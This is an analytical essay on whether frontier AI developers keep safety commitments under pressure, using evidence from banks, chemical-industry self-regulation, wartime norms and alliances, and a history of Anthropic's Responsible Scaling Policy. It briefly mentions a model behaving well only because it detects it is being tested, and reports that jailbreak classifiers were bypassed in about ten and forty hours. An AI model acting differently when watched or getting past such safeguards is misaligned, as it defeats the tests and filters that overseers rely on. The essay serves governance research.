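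It is unclear how much of this applies to AI developers, because the study measured employment models, not safety norms, and most of its firms were much smaller than today's frontier developers. But many researchers chose their employer partly for its attitude to safety, so a developer's caution can be part of its bargain with its staff. A developer that breaks this bargain should expect to lose some of its most experienced people. That prospect may deter it only once, because after those people leave, fewer of their colleagues will object to the next change.

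Little more than half of the founders' models survived the first several years, even in firms where changing the model was associated with serious harm. That share can serve as a rough starting estimate for other young technology companies. Someone who knows only that such a company began with certain norms should not be very confident that it still has them.

### What threat does to a routine

Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton argued in 1981 that organisations under threat take in less information, centralise control and fall back on what they have practised most. They called this threat rigidity. It can help if the threat is familiar, but it can be disastrous if the threat requires a new response.

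The staff in the example above have run the hacking tests at every launch, so in an emergency they will probably run them again without much discussion. Suppose, though, that the results are bad and the company has promised to pause in that case. Everyone there knows how to ship a model, but nobody has ever stopped a launch, and no one is sure who has the authority, how long the pause should last or what to tell customers. The company may carry out the tests in its if-then commitment, because it has practised them, and still fail to pause.

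Threat rigidity also makes dissenting experts much less likely to be heard, even if they keep their jobs and their right to object. In a calm period, a researcher who doubts a test result can go to several managers and wait for a reply. In a crisis, a few executives make the decisions and have time for only a few advisers.

Sydow and colleagues note that a crisis can instead make an organisation leave its old path. Both this and threat rigidity can happen, though they seem to contradict each other. A rival's new model gives a company no reason to doubt its own routines, so the company will probably do the usual things faster. But an incident that the company's tests failed to catch discredits its testing routine and gives people who wanted a better one a chance to replace it.

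### Learning to stop before it is necessary

Developers that plan to use AI systems for alignment research would probably have to work in stages. At each stage, a developer would check whether its current model was safe to use, put it to work on alignment, and then check whether it was safe to train a more capable one. Either check might fail, so the plan depends on the developer being able to stop, possibly for months and without a date for starting again.

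Stopping is difficult for ordinary reasons. The warning signs may be ambiguous, and the people interpreting them usually prefer to carry on. Managers need to find other work for hundreds of engineers. If they tell the engineers to find their own, some will go on making the models more capable. Staff worried about their jobs will press for a restart. Researchers who think the pause is a mistake can take their knowledge to a competitor, which moves some of the dangerous work elsewhere without slowing it.

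A company can prepare for most of this while the pressure is low. It can decide who may call a halt, give affected staff useful work to do, and hire capabilities researchers who accept that they may have to stop. It can also halt a real training run for a few days as a rehearsal, which would soon show whether the plan works in practice. Some industries go further and let any worker stop a job that looks unsafe.

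The usual models for such a company are high-reliability organisations, such as nuclear power plants and aircraft carriers, which do dangerous work with remarkably few serious accidents. They treat a near miss as evidence that something is wrong, and they let the person who knows most about a problem take charge of it, regardless of rank. Threat rigidity pushes authority toward the top, so staff need a lot of practice before they will defer to a junior expert in an emergency. Building such a culture can take years, so a developer that waited for the research window to open would probably start too late.

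One weakness of the comparison is that AI developers get less clear feedback than a carrier's crew, which practises landings constantly and sees at once when one goes badly. A model might behave well only because it detects that it is being tested. When nothing seems to go wrong, people relax, as laboratory workers do about safety rules they come to see as excessive. It is also unclear how much of the safety is due to culture, because nuclear plants answer to regulators who can shut them down. A developer without such a regulator may find the same habits much harder to maintain.

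### Speed is a habit too

Every mechanism that preserves a safety test also preserves the habit of shipping quickly, and developers get far more practice at shipping. Staff win promotions for launches, customers expect regular improvements, and each release makes the next one easier. Sydow and colleagues cite newspapers whose print routines left them unable to exploit opportunities online. If habits can persist even when they harm a company's own business, they can presumably also keep it to a release schedule when other people's safety is at stake.

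A defender of early safety work can reply that safety habits conflict with the habit of shipping quickly only when a safeguard causes delay. If a test is built into the release process, the company repeats it with every release, so shipping quickly helps to preserve the test. I find this convincing for quick, routine safeguards, but not for a long pause, which a company will rarely practise and which interrupts its most practised habit, shipping quickly. Path dependence therefore does little to protect commitments to pause, which would matter most if a model turned out to be catastrophically dangerous.

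### New people and new leaders

Fast growth can dilute a company's norms even if nobody decides to change them. Suppose a developer grows from 200 people to 2,000 in two years, and loses its original staff at the Stanford firms' average rate of 13% a year. About 150 of the original 200 would remain, less than 8% of the company. Most of the staff would know about the early commitments only from documents and colleagues.

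Newcomers learn from the routines they find, and if the organization is completely locked in to those routines, they have to follow them. But Sydow and colleagues add that an established pattern can gradually dissolve if new members never fully absorb it. So as a company grows, an approval required by its release software should last better than an informal norm of speaking up. The approval can still become a formality with little complaint if few people remember what it is for.

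Changes of leadership look more dangerous. In Hannan and colleagues' sample, only 18 of the 60 firms that had appointed a chief executive from outside (30%) had kept the founder's model unchanged, compared with 63 of the other 96 (66%). A firm can therefore replace its leader and keep its norms, but most of these firms didn't. Some boards may have chosen an outsider because they wanted a different kind of company. Appointing an outsider did not noticeably raise the risk of failure by itself. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007), what counted was whether the original model survived the transition.

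Keeping the same leader doesn't guarantee that a firm will keep its model either. A third of the firms without an outside chief executive had changed theirs. This is the more relevant case for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose co-founders Sam Altman and Dario Amodei still run them. Baron and colleagues found tentative evidence that changing the model drove away more staff when the firm's first chief executive was still in charge. They suggest that employees mind more when the person who made the original bargain breaks it.

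## What do crises in other organisations show?

Theory leaves open whether early habits survive a crisis, so this section looks at organisations that have been through one. Banks are especially useful because they have to publish a good deal about how they manage risk, and their share prices provide a measure of how badly each one suffers. Researchers have also studied companies in a recession, chemical manufacturers that signed a safety pledge, and states at war. None of these works quite like a frontier AI developer, but AI's own crises are too few and too recent to be the only evidence.

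### Did strong risk managers protect their banks?

Before the financial crisis of 2007–2008, traders at many banks had an incentive to make bets that paid well in most years but occasionally lost very large sums. Banks employ risk managers to stop such bets, much as AI developers employ safety staff to stop dangerous launches, and both groups have to restrain the colleagues who bring in the money.

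Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed bank holding companies that owned 78% of American banking assets in 2007. They searched each company's annual filings for six signs that risk managers had power:

- The bank had a chief risk officer.
- That officer was an executive of the company.
- The officer was among its five best-paid executives.
- The officer's pay was high relative to the chief executive's.
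- At least one independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in banking or finance.
- The committee met more often than the average bank's.

They combined the six signs into one index, giving most weight to those that tended to occur together. Then they compared each bank's average score for 2005 and 2006 with what happened to the bank in 2007 and 2008.

Banks with higher scores had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns in the crisis. They also had lower tail risk, which Ellul and Yerramilli measured as the average fall in a bank's shares on the worst 5% of trading days. A bank one standard deviation higher on the index (roughly the distance from an average bank to one in the top sixth) had about 11% less tail risk. Its profits relative to assets were also higher, by an amount equal to 89% of the average for those two years. Ellul and Yerramilli urge great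 caution about the size of these effects, because a simple comparison between banks can't account for unmeasured differences between them.

It is less clear whether strong risk managers kept their banks away from the mortgages that started the crisis. High-scoring banks held fewer mortgage-backed securities without government backing, but the difference shrank and lost statistical significance once the analysis adjusted for the disproportionately large holdings of the biggest banks.

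In 1994 only 40% of the banks had a chief risk officer. By 2008 all of them did, so having one no longer distinguished one bank from another. Powerful risk officers were much less common. Even in 2009, the risk officer was among the five best-paid executives at only 43.5% of the banks. Similarly, outsiders may learn little from the fact that a frontier developer has a head of safety until they know whether that person can delay a launch.

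Strong risk management scores went with better share returns in 2007 and 2008 but not in other years, so investors would have had trouble seeing its value before the crisis. A manager looking for savings in 2005 could have correctly argued that shareholders were getting no visible reward for the risk department.

### Cautious banks, or banks that became cautious?

A cautious bank might appoint powerful risk managers and also make safer loans, without the managers having much influence on the loans. The index would then identify cautious banks rather than measure a restraint on them. Von Stein made the same objection to Beth Simmons's *International Law and State Behavior* (2000), which credited the International Monetary Fund's treaty with restraining the states that signed it.

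Screening alone can produce a large gap between companies that sign a pledge and those that don't. Suppose 100 companies face a crisis. Fifty are careful, each with an 80% chance of keeping a certain safeguard, and fifty are careless, each with a 20% chance. Before the crisis, 40 of the careful companies and 10 of the careless ones sign a pledge that has no effect. On average, 34 of the 50 signers (68%) will keep the safeguard, compared with 16 of the 50 non-signers (32%). Anyone who simply compared the two groups would wrongly conclude that the pledge raised the chance of keeping the safeguard by 36 percentage points.

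Ellul and Yerramilli tried to avoid this problem by comparing each bank with itself. In their data for 1995 to 2010, a bank whose index had risen usually had lower tail risk the following year. A rise of one standard deviation went with a reduction of about 13%, which would take the average loss on the worst days from 4.7% to about 4.1%. A bank's permanent character can't explain that result, but a change of attitude could, if the bank's leaders became more fearful and both strengthened the risk department and sold the risky assets.

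Ellul and Yerramilli therefore looked for a reason to strengthen risk management that came from outside the bank. Many banks had strengthened theirs between 1998 and 2000, and a bank was more likely to have a high score later if others of a similar size had raised their scores. The part of a bank's score predicted by its peers' changes was still associated with better results in the crisis. This supports the constraint explanation if the peers' changes affected a bank's later losses only through its own risk management. That assumption is open to doubt, because banks of similar size often have similar customers and supervisors. Ellul and Yerramilli think that both explanations matter in practice and are very hard to separate.

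### Why one crisis predicts the next

In August 1998 Russia defaulted on its debt. Investors fled from risky assets, and the Federal Reserve had to organise a private rescue of Long-Term Capital Management, a large hedge fund. Robert Rubin, the American treasury secretary, called it the worst financial crisis in fifty years. After a bigger crisis began in 2007, Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz (2011) asked in *This Time Is the Same* whether the banks that suffered most in 1998 had learned from the experience.

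The study covered 347 American financial firms, nearly all of them banks, that existed in 1998 and still existed at the end of 2006. For 1998, it measured how far each firm's shares fell from early August to their lowest point of the year, which was 26% on average. For the later crisis, it used share returns from July 2007 to December 2008, when the average firm's shares lost 31% a year. For each percentage point a firm's shares had fallen in 1998, they lost an extra 0.66 percentage points a year in the later crisis, on average.

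The relationship was only slightly weaker after adjusting for a bank's size, borrowing and other characteristics. A bank whose 1998 result was one standard deviation worse lost about 6 percentage points more a year in the later crisis. It was also 5 percentage points more likely to fail, in a sample where 7.5% failed.

This persistence was far from complete. If the two crises had been unrelated, about 39 of the 347 firms would have been in the worst third both times, but 51 were. A firm in the worst third in 1998 therefore had about a 44% chance of being there again, rather than 33%. Most of the predictive power came from the fifth of firms that had done worst in 1998, and the 1998 result predicted nothing for the smaller half of the firms by size. Large banks may have expected a government rescue, or they may just have been harder to change. The very largest banks, with assets above $50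 billion, were no more predictable than the rest, which counts somewhat against the rescue explanation.

Fahlenbrach and colleagues then repeated the analysis with calm periods. Returns over fifty trading days in the late summer and autumn of 1997 did not predict returns in 2007–2008, whereas returns in the 1998 crisis did. Losses in 1998 did not predict returns in the good times of 2005 and 2006, and returns in one good period did not predict returns in another.

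The reason is probably that ordinary years don't test whether a bank can survive losing its short-term funding. A bank can borrow for a few weeks at a time, buy assets that it couldn't sell quickly, and do very well until its lenders all refuse to renew the loans at once. Russian bonds set off one crisis and American mortgages the other, but banks that depended on short-term loans were in trouble both times. At the end of 2006, short-term borrowing made up 18% of liabilities at the 51 firms that did badly in both crises, compared with 8.5% at other firms. The 51 firms also had about 30% more leverage and had been growing much faster. The same differences existed before 1998.

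An observer in 2006 could therefore have learned something about the coming crisis from how a bank financed itself, but not from how well it was doing. The equivalent for a frontier developer would be to look at how much it has already risked on its next launch, rather than at its record of trouble-free launches. A developer that has promised customers a model by a certain date and borrowed against the revenue will find a delay much harder to accept than one that has left room in its schedule and finances.

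Executives said they had learned from 1998. Lehman Brothers had the same chief executive in both crises, and he was quoted in March 2008 as saying, "We learned a ton in '98". Lehman went bankrupt that September. Some anecdotes suggest that executives did learn. For example, a Goldman Sachs executive who remembered 1998 got permission in 2004 to borrow for longer periods. But Ellul and Yerramilli found that the banks with the most tail risk in 1998 had weaker risk management over the following decade. Nearly every bank strengthened its controls after 1999, but those that had suffered most did not strengthen theirs more than the others.

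Firms' performance in the earlier crisis predicted their performance in the later one about as well whether or not the chief executive had changed. About 43% of the firms had the same chief executive in 1998 and 2006. According to Freeman News' *Research Notes* (2012), which describes the version published in the *Journal of Finance*, the findings are consistent with a lasting risk culture, a lasting business model, or both. Among the Stanford start-ups, a new chief executive from outside often coincided with a change of model. Habits may depend less on individuals in older and larger organisations, in which case frontier developers are somewhere between the start-ups and the firms in the crisis study.

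This study's main weakness is that it measures banks' share returns, which depend partly on luck, rather than their managers' conduct. Fahlenbrach and colleagues admit that some banks may have responded to 1998 by buying assets that looked safer but turned out to be terrible. They also had to leave out any bank that disappeared between the crises. When they used a statistical method that gives less weight to extreme cases, the result for the full sample was no longer significant at the usual level.

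Still, the comparison with calm periods is the closest thing available to a direct test of the question about AI developers. It suggests giving a developer's conduct in its first real crisis more weight than several years of uneventful launches. But a single crisis doesn't justify much confidence, because more than half of the firms in the worst third in 1998 were not in the worst third in the next crisis.

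### What companies cut in a recession

The recession of 2008–2009 put pressure on nearly all companies at once, including those with expensive programmes for their workers, their communities or the environment. Bansal, Jiang and Jung (2015), in *Managing Responsibly in Tough Economic Times*, tracked what 1,666 American companies did with these programmes from 2003 to 2009. They could treat the recession as a natural experiment because the companies hadn't chosen when it would come.

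*The Subtleties of CSR in Hard Times*, published by strategy+business, distinguishes tactical commitments to corporate social responsibility from strategic ones. A tactical commitment is typically a one-off donation, which a company can stop the following year without upsetting its shareholders. A strategic commitment takes years and changes how the company works, for example by reorganising its suppliers to reduce environmental damage or rewriting its employment rules to protect workers' rights. The article reports that the large companies studied cut back on average in hard times, but those with comparatively strong finances tended to keep their strategic commitments, and some increased them.

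This supports the idea that people find it harder to remove commitments they have built into the company's routines. But financial strength mattered too, which limits that protection. A company doing better than its competitors has less need to cut anything, so some of these commitments may have survived because they had become relatively cheap to keep. A frontier developer that has just fallen behind a rival is in a worse position to keep its commitments.

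Companies may also have kept the programmes that were good for business. DesJardine, Bansal and Yang examined 963 American firms in the same crisis and found that strategic social and environmental practices helped firms limit their losses and recover more than tactical ones did. If the same holds for AI, developers are more likely to keep safeguards that customers want. A business that puts a chatbot on its website will pay for filters that stop it from giving dangerous advice. The developer therefore has a commercial reason to maintain those filters even in a bad year, whereas it earns nothing extra by pausing.

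The evidence on what companies kept is fairly weak because the researchers used ratings based on media reports, expert opinion and company surveys. A company that quietly halved a programme's staff but kept the programme's name and web page might have lost little or nothing in the ratings.

### A pledge without penalties

An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984 and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 its main American trade association created Responsible Care, a programme for continuously improving safety and reducing pollution that every member had to adopt. The association's roughly 180 members made most of the industry's output.

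King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, asked whether such a pledge could work when nobody enforced it. The pledge had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets. The pollution code required an "ongoing reduction" of waste but set no amount, so a company could meet it by using less paper in its offices. Once a year each company graded its own progress and its chief executive signed the result, and no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could in theory expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but it never had.

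King and Lenox compared members with chemical companies that had not joined and found no sign that members were improving faster. There were reasons to expect some effect: executives met regularly and could embarrass a colleague whose company was falling behind, engineers could copy each other's best methods, and new employees might come to see the codes as the normal way to run a plant. King and Lenox concluded that an industry will struggle to regulate itself effectively without explicit penalties, because some companies will join for the reputation and skip the work.

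A shared pledge can even make it harder for outsiders to tell which companies are serious. Without one, each company responds to public pressure in its own way, and the differences help outsiders judge. King and Lenox argue that when every company has signed the same code, it acts as a "smoke screen" that hides the careless ones. After an accident, a company can also cite its membership in the scheme as evidence that it was following accepted practice.

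Lenox told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that the industry as a whole was becoming cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. Members of Responsible Care were becoming cleaner too, so a study of members alone would have wrongly credited the programme. The same mistake is easy to make with AI. If all frontier developers improve their security as their models become more valuable to thieves, a developer with a safety framework will improve too, whether or not the framework helps.

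The industry replied in the same article that it had since replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. The nuclear power industry's body went further and twice passed its criticisms of a plant to the government regulator, which in one case ordered the plant to shut down.

Responsible Care tested how companies behave when facing routine costs, not a crisis. But if companies don't keep a pledge when it is moderately expensive, they are unlikely to keep it when it is very expensive. Safety frameworks have a similar weakness when the developer sets the threshold, runs the test and judges the result.

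### Rules and habits in the Second World War

Wartime conduct allows a more direct comparison between written rules and established habits. Between the world wars, governments tried to restrict submarine attacks on merchant ships, the use of poison gas and the bombing of civilians. In *Which Norms Matter?*, the political scientist Jeffrey Legro (1997) judged each rule's strength by how specific it was, how long it had lasted and how widely states accepted it. He then asked whether the rule's strength or the culture of the armed services concerned, meaning their settled beliefs about the right way to fight, better predicted restraint.

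| Practice | Rule before the war | Habits of the services | What happened in Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships | Strongest: a detailed protocol that the main naval powers accepted | Germany's submariners prepared to attack trade, while Britain's navy used submarines mainly to support its battle fleet | Germany abandoned the limits within months, and Britain kept to them longer |
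| Poison gas | Weaker: a 1925 treaty banned its use but not its possession, and the United States had not ratified it | Armies disliked gas and had not built their plans around it | Neither side used it on the battlefield |
| Bombing of civilians | Weakest: no specific treaty in force | Britain's bomber force existed to attack the enemy's homeland, while Germany's air force mainly supported its army | Restraint broke down in 1940, with Britain escalating first on Legro's account |

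Legro concluded that what the military services were used to doing predicted their conduct better than what their governments had signed. The protocol of 1936 said that a submarine must not sink a merchant ship before putting its passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted. Germany had accepted this, but its navy had few large surface ships and had spent years thinking about how to cut off British trade. The limits on submarines failed, while restraint held on gas, even though the rule on gas was less complete.

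Some of this has other explanations. Each side feared that the other would retaliate with gas. A service's culture also partly reflects its circumstances, so Germany's shortage of battleships may explain both its habits and its conduct. And with only three practices and a few countries to compare, it is easy to find a culture that fits once the outcome is known.

Habit only partly explains how the United States used its submarines in the Second World War. Their crews had trained mainly to attack warships, yet the navy ordered unrestricted attacks on Japanese shipping within hours of Pearl Harbor. Leaders can evidently drop a rule overnight even if their organisation has practised something else. Carrying out the new policy took longer, because many submarine captains were too cautious for it and the navy had to replace them. An AI developer's managers could similarly cancel a safety review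 in an afternoon. If its engineers are used to waiting for the review, some of them will hesitate, but determined managers can find others who will go ahead without it.

### How often did allies keep their word?

States have kept many promises that demanded sacrifice, including promises to go to war. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000) found that states honoured their alliance commitments about 75% of the time when wars between 1816 and 1944 triggered them. Alan Sabrosky had earlier put the figure at 27%. Leeds and her colleagues got a higher figure largely because they read what each treaty required. A state that has promised only to stay neutral, for instance, keeps its promise by staying out of the war.

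Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War*, used updated data extending to 2003 and found that allies fulfilled their commitments 50% of the time. The rate was 66% before 1945 and 22% afterwards, so roughly two-thirds of the drop from 75% came from adding the later wars and the rest from revising the earlier record.

The rate also depended on what states had promised. They kept 78% of promises to stay neutral and 74% of promises to join in an attack, but only 41% of promises to defend an ally and 37% of promises not to attack each other. States probably joined attacks so reliably, despite the expense, because they usually sign such treaties when they already want the war and expect it soon. A promise of defence may fall due decades later, at a moment an enemy chooses. An if-then commitment is much more like a promise of defence, because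 the developer makes it without knowing when a model will reach the threshold or how the company will be doing at the time.

Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, found that the states that broke their alliance promises were disproportionately those whose power or political system had changed since they signed. Major powers and non-democracies, which she expected to suffer less for breaking their word, were also less reliable. Her result on changes in power is worrying for AI because a developer's revenue can grow 47-fold in little more than a year, and few states have ever changed that fast.

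On the other hand, figures from wars probably make alliances look less reliable than they are. An aggressor that expects an ally to fight may never attack, so the most convincing promises are seldom tested. Governments may likewise put pressure on the developers they expect to give way. If so, the public record will overrepresent broken promises.

### How far does this apply to AI developers?

Written promises seem to hold better when someone depends on them and will notice immediately if they are broken. An ally under attack knows whether help has arrived, but people living near a chemical plant couldn't tell how hard its managers were trying to reduce waste. Outsiders are in much the same position as those residents when a developer says it has tested a model thoroughly. They would be better able to check the claim if the developer let independent evaluators work inside the company and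 publish their findings.

The bank study suggests more useful questions about capacity than whether a developer has a safety team. Is the head of safety an executive? Does that person earn as much as the people who run the products? Does anyone on the board's safety committee understand the subject, and how often does the committee meet? The answers were available for banks because listed companies must publish the pay of their five highest-paid executives. A privately owned developer can withhold such information, leaving outsiders to rely on what it volunteers or what employees reveal.

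Even a developer that scored well might get less protection than a bank would. A bank that takes foolish risks loses its own money, so its risk manager can argue for caution in terms shareholders understand. Most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people outside the company, so a developer's head of safety will sometimes have to ask for things that hurt the business. The evidence from banks doesn't show that a powerful risk officer wins such arguments.

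Learning is also likely to be harder for AI developers, because the feedback they get is so unclear. Banks found out within weeks how much they had lost in 1998, but the worst affected still didn't strengthen their controls more than the others did.

Fast growth is another reason for concern. The average firm in Fahlenbrach and colleagues' sample was increasing its assets by about 11% a year before the later crisis, and those that did badly in both crises had grown considerably faster. Every leading AI developer would be in the fast-growing group. The comparison is loose, because a bank can grow quickly by lending to people who won't repay, whereas a developer usually grows by selling something customers want. But fast growth makes it harder for any organisation to check its own work.

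Armed services at war differ from AI developers in two ways. They face an enemy that is trying to destroy them, which is a much better excuse for dropping a rule than losing some customers. Their members also can't resign over an order and join a rival, as AI researchers can. A company that needs its researchers therefore has to take their objections more seriously. This restraint was missing in the services Legro studied, and it lasts only as long as the researchers care and the company can't easily replace them.

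The most useful episodes for a forecast are therefore those in which keeping a safeguard required a developer to give something up. Some developers have already faced this when they reached deadlines and thresholds that they had set for themselves in easier times. Those episodes were small compared with a financial crash or a war, but if banks are any guide, they are better evidence than the quiet years before them.

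## What happened when costly promises fell due?

In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind, and OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. Neither promise still stands in its original form. Anthropic rewrote its policy openly after a year of internal argument and kept the safeguards it had already built. OpenAI reportedly never came close to delivering the computing power, and after ten months it dissolved the team that was meant to use it.

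### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic modelled its Responsible Scaling Policy on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Its AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, required stricter safeguards for more dangerous abilities. Anthropic put its best model at the time, Claude 2, at ASL-2 because it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was too unreliable to add much to what a search engine could find. A model would need ASL-3 safeguards if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it passed half of a set of tasks testing whether it could survive and copy itself without human help.

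Anthropic promised that before training such a model, it would make its security strong enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal the weights. Before releasing the model, it would have world-class experts try to get the model to help with a catastrophic attack, and would go ahead only if they failed. Staff would run tests each time the computing power used to train a model had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. If the tests showed that a model was close to the next level and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to document and test its procedure for pausing. It expected the ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might start to matter within a year or two.

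In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, Anthropic said it was adopting its policy unilaterally. It called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part.

The policy's formal rules made it easy to change. The board could amend it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company, as long as Anthropic published the change before it took effect. Anthropic said at the launch that "rapid iteration and course correction" would almost certainly be necessary, but it expected most changes to be small. It mentioned a substantial loosening only for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe. Ordinary competition would not justify one, and Anthropic explained in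 a footnote that it would not measure the danger of its models against what rivals' models could already do, because another company's dangerous model wouldn't make it acceptable for Anthropic to have one too.

### How the exit widened

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the emergency clause with a much broader one. The new clause allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the danger. If it did so, it would have to admit how dangerous AI systems had become, including its own, and press the American government to regulate them. Williams and Freund conclude that this made all of the policy's commitments conditional in principle.

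Anthropic also gave itself more discretion over testing. It doubled the interval between routine tests to six months, and it replaced tests fixed in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold. According to the list of changes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company stopped fixing tests in advance because the most accurate ones changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. But the new rules also gave Anthropic more say over what counted as a bad result, and it had a lot to lose from one.

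Anthropic's public description of the policy changed much less. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that took effect on 14 May 2025 still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Some of its staff were already trying to replace that commitment. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026) dates his own push for a new version to February 2025. Outsiders who relied on the policy that May therefore knew less than people inside the company about how likely it was to last.

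Karnofsky is well placed to describe these policies, but he is not neutral. In 2023 he worked with METR on the idea behind them, and he later wrote the Carnegie Endowment's paper on if-then commitments. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on the new version. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Even so, his account of how such a policy works inside a frontier developer is the most detailed available, and he is frank about what went wrong.

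### The promise Anthropic kept

In May 2025 Anthropic decided it could no longer make a good enough case that its newest model would give little help to someone building a chemical or biological weapon. It switched on the ASL-3 protections even though it couldn't show that the model was dangerous.

The most demanding of these was resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving help it is supposed to refuse. Researchers built classifiers to catch them, and Karnofsky thinks they made this a priority largely because of the policy. Engineers also had to fit the classifiers into the systems that serve customers and keep those systems fast and cheap. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless questions were blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure companies reselling Claude ran the same checks. Many of these people had other work and their own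 opinions about what was dangerous. The policy gave them a shared public goal, and the Responsible Scaling Officer tracked decisions that might endanger that goal.

Anthropic then published a report on why it believed it had met the standard. This made its safeguard slightly harder to weaken, because when staff later considered changing a classifier or granting an exemption, someone would often point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

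Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have reached this level of protection without something like the policy. ASL-3 is therefore the best evidence in this case that a promise constrained the company, because it seems to have changed Anthropic's conduct as well as revealing its character. However, some other developers have installed similar classifiers. They may have been copying Anthropic, in which case the policy achieved even more than Karnofsky claims, but if they had their own reasons, Anthropic might have built its classifiers without a policy.

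The protection is also far from complete. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, estimated in reply to Karnofsky that anyone could jailbreak any current model with about ten hours of work. His main example involved a chemical weapon, which the classifiers did not cover at the time. But a member of the team behind that example said they later got past the biological filters too, in about 40 hours, and that Anthropic then fixed the flaw. Karnofsky is unsure whether the classifiers were worth the effort.

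The results on security were more mixed. Some staff thought ASL-3 meant that even a skilled employee with access to the weights couldn't steal them, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard didn't cover such insiders. He thinks Anthropic could probably have met that lower standard without its most prominent new measure, a limit on how fast data could leave its systems. He worries that such measures drew attention away from many small, dull improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks.

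Anthropic says it was able to introduce ASL-3 "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". So it kept a promise that took a good deal of work but did not require it to stop.

### Why the next promise was different

The next level would probably have required Anthropic to protect its weights from hackers working for governments. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that a model would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky thought the only plausible ways to build such strong security in that time were to pause development, potentially for years, or to restrict the models so tightly that the effect would be similar. The research organisation RAND had described the highest level of security, meant to stop the most capable states, as "currently not possible".

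People work harder toward a goal they think they can reach, and Karnofsky noticed that staff lacked the urgency they had brought to ASL-3. They could either gamble on ambitious projects that would probably fail or make gradual improvements and hope the deadline was far off.

Anthropic would decide for itself when the deadline had arrived, and it had a strong reason to decide that it hadn't. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think this led Anthropic to make any unreasonable calls, but he was under that pressure himself and may not have noticed if it affected how he read ambiguous evidence.

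The evidence was very ambiguous. Karnofsky describes a "grey zone" between being unable to show that a model is safe and being able to persuade others that it is dangerous. Suppose a cautious developer will call a model safe only if the chance that it would seriously help terrorists is below 5%, while governments will act only if the chance is above 80%. If the chance is 30%, the developer would have to stop but couldn't convince anyone else to.

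Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer make a strong argument that they are safe, but the results don't prove that they are dangerous. It supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Nine months after Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, Karnofsky wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high.

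The early policies depended on this gap being narrow. Under them, a developer would reach a threshold, stop or add safeguards, and use what it had found to persuade governments to impose the same rules on everyone. If the evidence is unpersuasive, a pause looks like a false alarm. Karnofsky expects that competitors close behind would treat the pause as an opportunity, and that it might even help them raise money and recruit.

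Karnofsky therefore predicts that no frontier developer will pause or slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this one. This is an insider's judgement rather than a study's finding. It could also be partly self-fulfilling, because a developer that expects nobody else to pause has less reason to pause itself. Anthropic paused some of its training in the summer of 2026, but this is only a weak test of the forecast, since the pause lasted weeks and followed incidents with its models. Karnofsky thinks stopping alone could be the right choice in some future circumstances, but he doesn't believe anyone can specify them well enough in advance to make a promise.

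### What version 3.0 removed and added

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic divided the old policy's requirements into those it would meet regardless of what its rivals did and those it thought the whole industry should meet. It put the most expensive requirements, including security against state-backed thieves, in the second group.

| | 2023 | October 2024 | February 2026 |
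|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards aren't ready in time | Pause training or delay release | Pause or delay | No general promise to pause |
| A rival has weaker safeguards | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency | Anthropic may lower its own | Strictest measures become recommendations for everyone |
| ASL-3 protections | Promised | Promised, then active from May 2025 | Kept, whatever rivals do |
| Reporting on danger | Test results, where possible | A case that each model is far enough from the thresholds | A report on overall risk every three to six months |

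Anthropic still makes a narrower promise to delay. It says it will hold back a model that could greatly speed up AI research if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It says it will also delay if it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors have better safeguards than it does. Anthropic could rarely be sure that either condition held, and it admits it will often have to use its best judgement.

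Anthropic replaced the general promise with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, Risk Reports and a form of external review. The Roadmap is a public list of goals, explicitly not hard commitments, against which the company grades itself. By 2 April, Anthropic had met two of these goals by launching some ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on its data retention policies. Launching a project is much easier than finishing one, so this shows only that the company was paying attention to the list.

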